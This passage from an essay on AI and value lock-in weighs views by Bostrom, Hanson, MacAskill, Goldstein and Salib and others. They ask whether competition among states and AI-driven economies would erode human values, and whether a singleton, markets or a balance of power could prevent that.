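Goldstein and Salib think the argument underestimates voters, who would demand redistribution if AI took their jobs. With enough redistributed tax money, people would remain the economy's main customers, and companies would still have to make what they wanted. Goldstein and Salib also dispute the comparison with oil states that ignore their citizens because they do not need to tax them. That comparison draws on the work of the economist Hazem Beblawi, who was describing states that live mainly on income from abroad. A government that taxed AI systems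 belonging to its own citizens would still need those citizens to pay.

This is a reasonable defence of a democracy with many owners of AI, but it hardly applies to the charter state, which owns its machines directly and so does not have to tax anyone. Redistribution may also reduce investment, so a democracy could protect its people well and still decline relative to a state that spends almost nothing on its residents.

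In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects more broadly that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that could stop it. People form movements, go on strike and change governments, sometimes because of what they expect rather than what has happened. In a bank run, depositors who fear a collapse withdraw their money and cause it. Fear of losing control to AI could similarly start a major conflict while people still had most of the power.

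Such resistance could preserve some rivals governed by people. But it would probably be stronger in some countries than in others, and if only one country limited AI, it might fall behind the rest.

### The spread of farming

Competition has previously taken the world in a direction few people chose. Assadi's example is the spread of farming, which began independently in several regions after the last ice age. Skeletons suggest that many early farmers were shorter and less healthy than the hunter-gatherers before them, and farming was often monotonous work. But the same land could feed many more farmers than hunter-gatherers.

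Farming could spread without making farmers happier. If the farming population grew by just 0.2 percentage points a year more than its neighbours, it could go from 1% of the combined population to 99% in about 4,600 years. A group of hunter-gatherers could refuse to farm, but that would not stop nearby farmers from multiplying and taking more land. People made sensible decisions about the next harvest without anyone deciding what the whole world should become.

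Most people alive today would not want to reverse the shift to farming, which eventually supported cities, science and medicine. An outcome that few would have chosen can still turn out well for those who inherit it, but they can welcome it only if they are able to value things.

In one future Bostrom describes, people have become emulations, which he calls uploads. They save money by hiring specialized programs to do their arithmetic, then their writing, and eventually to make decisions about their own lives. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves gradually lose out to more efficient competitors. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society with no conscious beings in it. In Bostrom's other scenario, the workers are conscious but spend all their time on repetitive tasks, because leisure reduces their output.

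Bostrom wants to undermine the belief that evolution can be trusted to lead somewhere good, but he doesn't claim that either future is likely. The tastes for music, games and friendship that helped people's ancestors might not help in new conditions. Some might survive as signals, as a peacock's tail advertises the bird's health. But he expects that advanced minds could let an auditor inspect them instead, which would take fewer resources than a display.

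Like Dai, Bostrom counts a steadily falling share of the world's wealth as a way of being outcompeted, even if those who fall behind never die out. He would still call this a disaster, because others would use nearly all the universe's resources for things of no value.

### Fixed values without a fixed institution

If the fittest values eventually win, values could stop changing even though no institution lasts. No one would be in charge, but competition in a stable world would make some set of values the most common. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson complains that discussions of lock-in confuse this process with a takeover, in which an immortal power imposes its values on everyone.

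Suppose ten groups start with equal resources and differ only in their values. The slowest grows at 2% a year, the next at 2.1%, and so on up to 2.9%. After 1,000 years the fastest group would have about 63% of all resources, and after 3,000 years about 95%. Any new group with different values would grow more slowly and remain small, so the world's values would be as fixed as if someone had written them into a charter.

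Institutions could still rise and fall in such a world. A successful state might split, go bankrupt or lose a war, but its successors would have much the same values because states with other values could not compete. A rival's freedom to change its goals would also matter less in the end, since it could keep its place only by adopting the goals that succeed. The charter state would survive this process only if its founders had happened to choose those values, or if following the charter weakened it so little that selection hardly affected it.

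This kind of convergence requires the same values to remain the fittest for a very long time. Several sets of values might instead coexist if each did best when rare or in a different place. A major invention or a new environment could also favour different values and restart the process, so values would be most likely to settle after technology had matured. Even then, they might not last forever. Hanson expects competition from alien civilizations in roughly a billion years.

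### Whether to limit competition

Bostrom concludes that if competition would by default remove what people value, only a singleton could prevent that. A single country that taxed mindless programs and subsidized conscious beings would become less productive, and competitors that cared only about output would outgrow it. A singleton has no competitors, so it could keep such a policy despite the lost productivity. Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world government, a stable alliance, and a moral code that people everywhere enforce, so it need not be a dictatorship.

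Bostrom's argument assumes that holding the values worth protecting puts beings at a disadvantage while they compete. If conscious beings could expand first and enjoy themselves later, they would keep their share without a singleton. But he doubts they could be sure of keeping their values intact until then.

In the passages from *What We Owe the Future* that Hanson quotes, MacAskill also warns that under unregulated competition, the ideologies with the greatest military power would suppress the rest. He suggests international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops a company from dominating a market. He also favours a "long reflection", perhaps lasting centuries, in which a safe society would debate what a good future is before doing anything irreversible. He admits the paradox that people would have to lock in some institutions to avoid locking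 in their values.

MacAskill can be right about both dangers only if some values put their holders at a greater competitive disadvantage than others. Good values must be enough of a handicap for free competition to threaten them, while a bad regime's values must be a small enough handicap for the regime to last. This is possible, since a regime that cares only about power gives up little by pursuing it. But it means that we can't determine whether competition would end a locked-in regime from a general claim about whether fixed values are a handicap.

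Hanson fears limits on competition more than competition itself. He suspects that people who want to limit competition believe they already know the best values and worry that these would lose. He guesses that values would converge much faster under central powers strong enough to regulate competition than under competition. He also doubts that deliberation among experts has changed values much in the past.

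Until recently, Hanson took some comfort in how badly large governments work. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he suggests that weak government may be a major reason past societies competed so much and adapted so well. Futarchy, his own invention, could change this. Under it, people vote on goals, and betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve them. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he imagines a world futarchy whose goal is to preserve itself and please its residents. It might be very good at preventing rivals from rising while humanity slowly dwindled to extinction.

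Hanson's preference for competition makes most sense if bad fixed values put a state at a large disadvantage, because competition would then remove a harmful charter state fairly quickly. But if the charter slowed the state's growth by only a hundredth of a percentage point a year, rivals would need about 35,000 years to reduce its share from 25% to 1%, unless they conquered it. Hanson also has to assume that a world government could hold to its goals long enough to do great harm, although he expects large institutions to decay. The two beliefs are compatible, because a decaying government can survive for a long time if nobody can replace it. He also has to accept that competition may eliminate values he likes.

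Other writers want to avoid both a world government and a free-for-all by keeping several powers in balance. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, argued in 2025 for spreading technology widely and developing tools that help defenders more than attackers. Goldstein and Salib rely on markets and democracy. They observe that no institution has ever been dominant in the sense that *AGI and Lock-in* requires, and that elections, individual rights and the separation of powers exist partly to prevent such dominance. Voters do not need to know the best policy in advance, because they can remove a government whose policies are failing.

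They are also sceptical of the long reflection. At just 3% annual growth, the world economy would be more than 360 times larger after 200 years. A society that wanted to finish reflecting before any radical change would have to prevent even that much growth, perhaps by banning advanced AI or space settlement. They add that if the proposal only means continued public debate, liberal societies have been doing that for centuries.

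A balance of power requires that no state's values put it at much of a competitive disadvantage. If two states start with equal output and one grows a percentage point faster each year, it will have 73% of their combined output after a century. For democracies to keep up, elections, welfare payments and a high standard of living would have to hold them back very little, or make up for it through better decisions and more innovation. Otherwise the democracies would need treaties, strong defences or transfers of technology.

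A balance of power that protected the democracies would probably protect the charter state too. Voters can't remove a foreign government, so liberal states would have to tolerate their neighbour's charter for as long as the balance held. They would also need some way to restrain a power that was outgrowing the others. Goldstein and Salib cite the breakup of Standard Oil as an example of how democracies restrain large companies, but the American government could do that because it was far stronger than any company. Anyone able to break up a great power would be strong enough to become the kind of central authority that Hanson fears.
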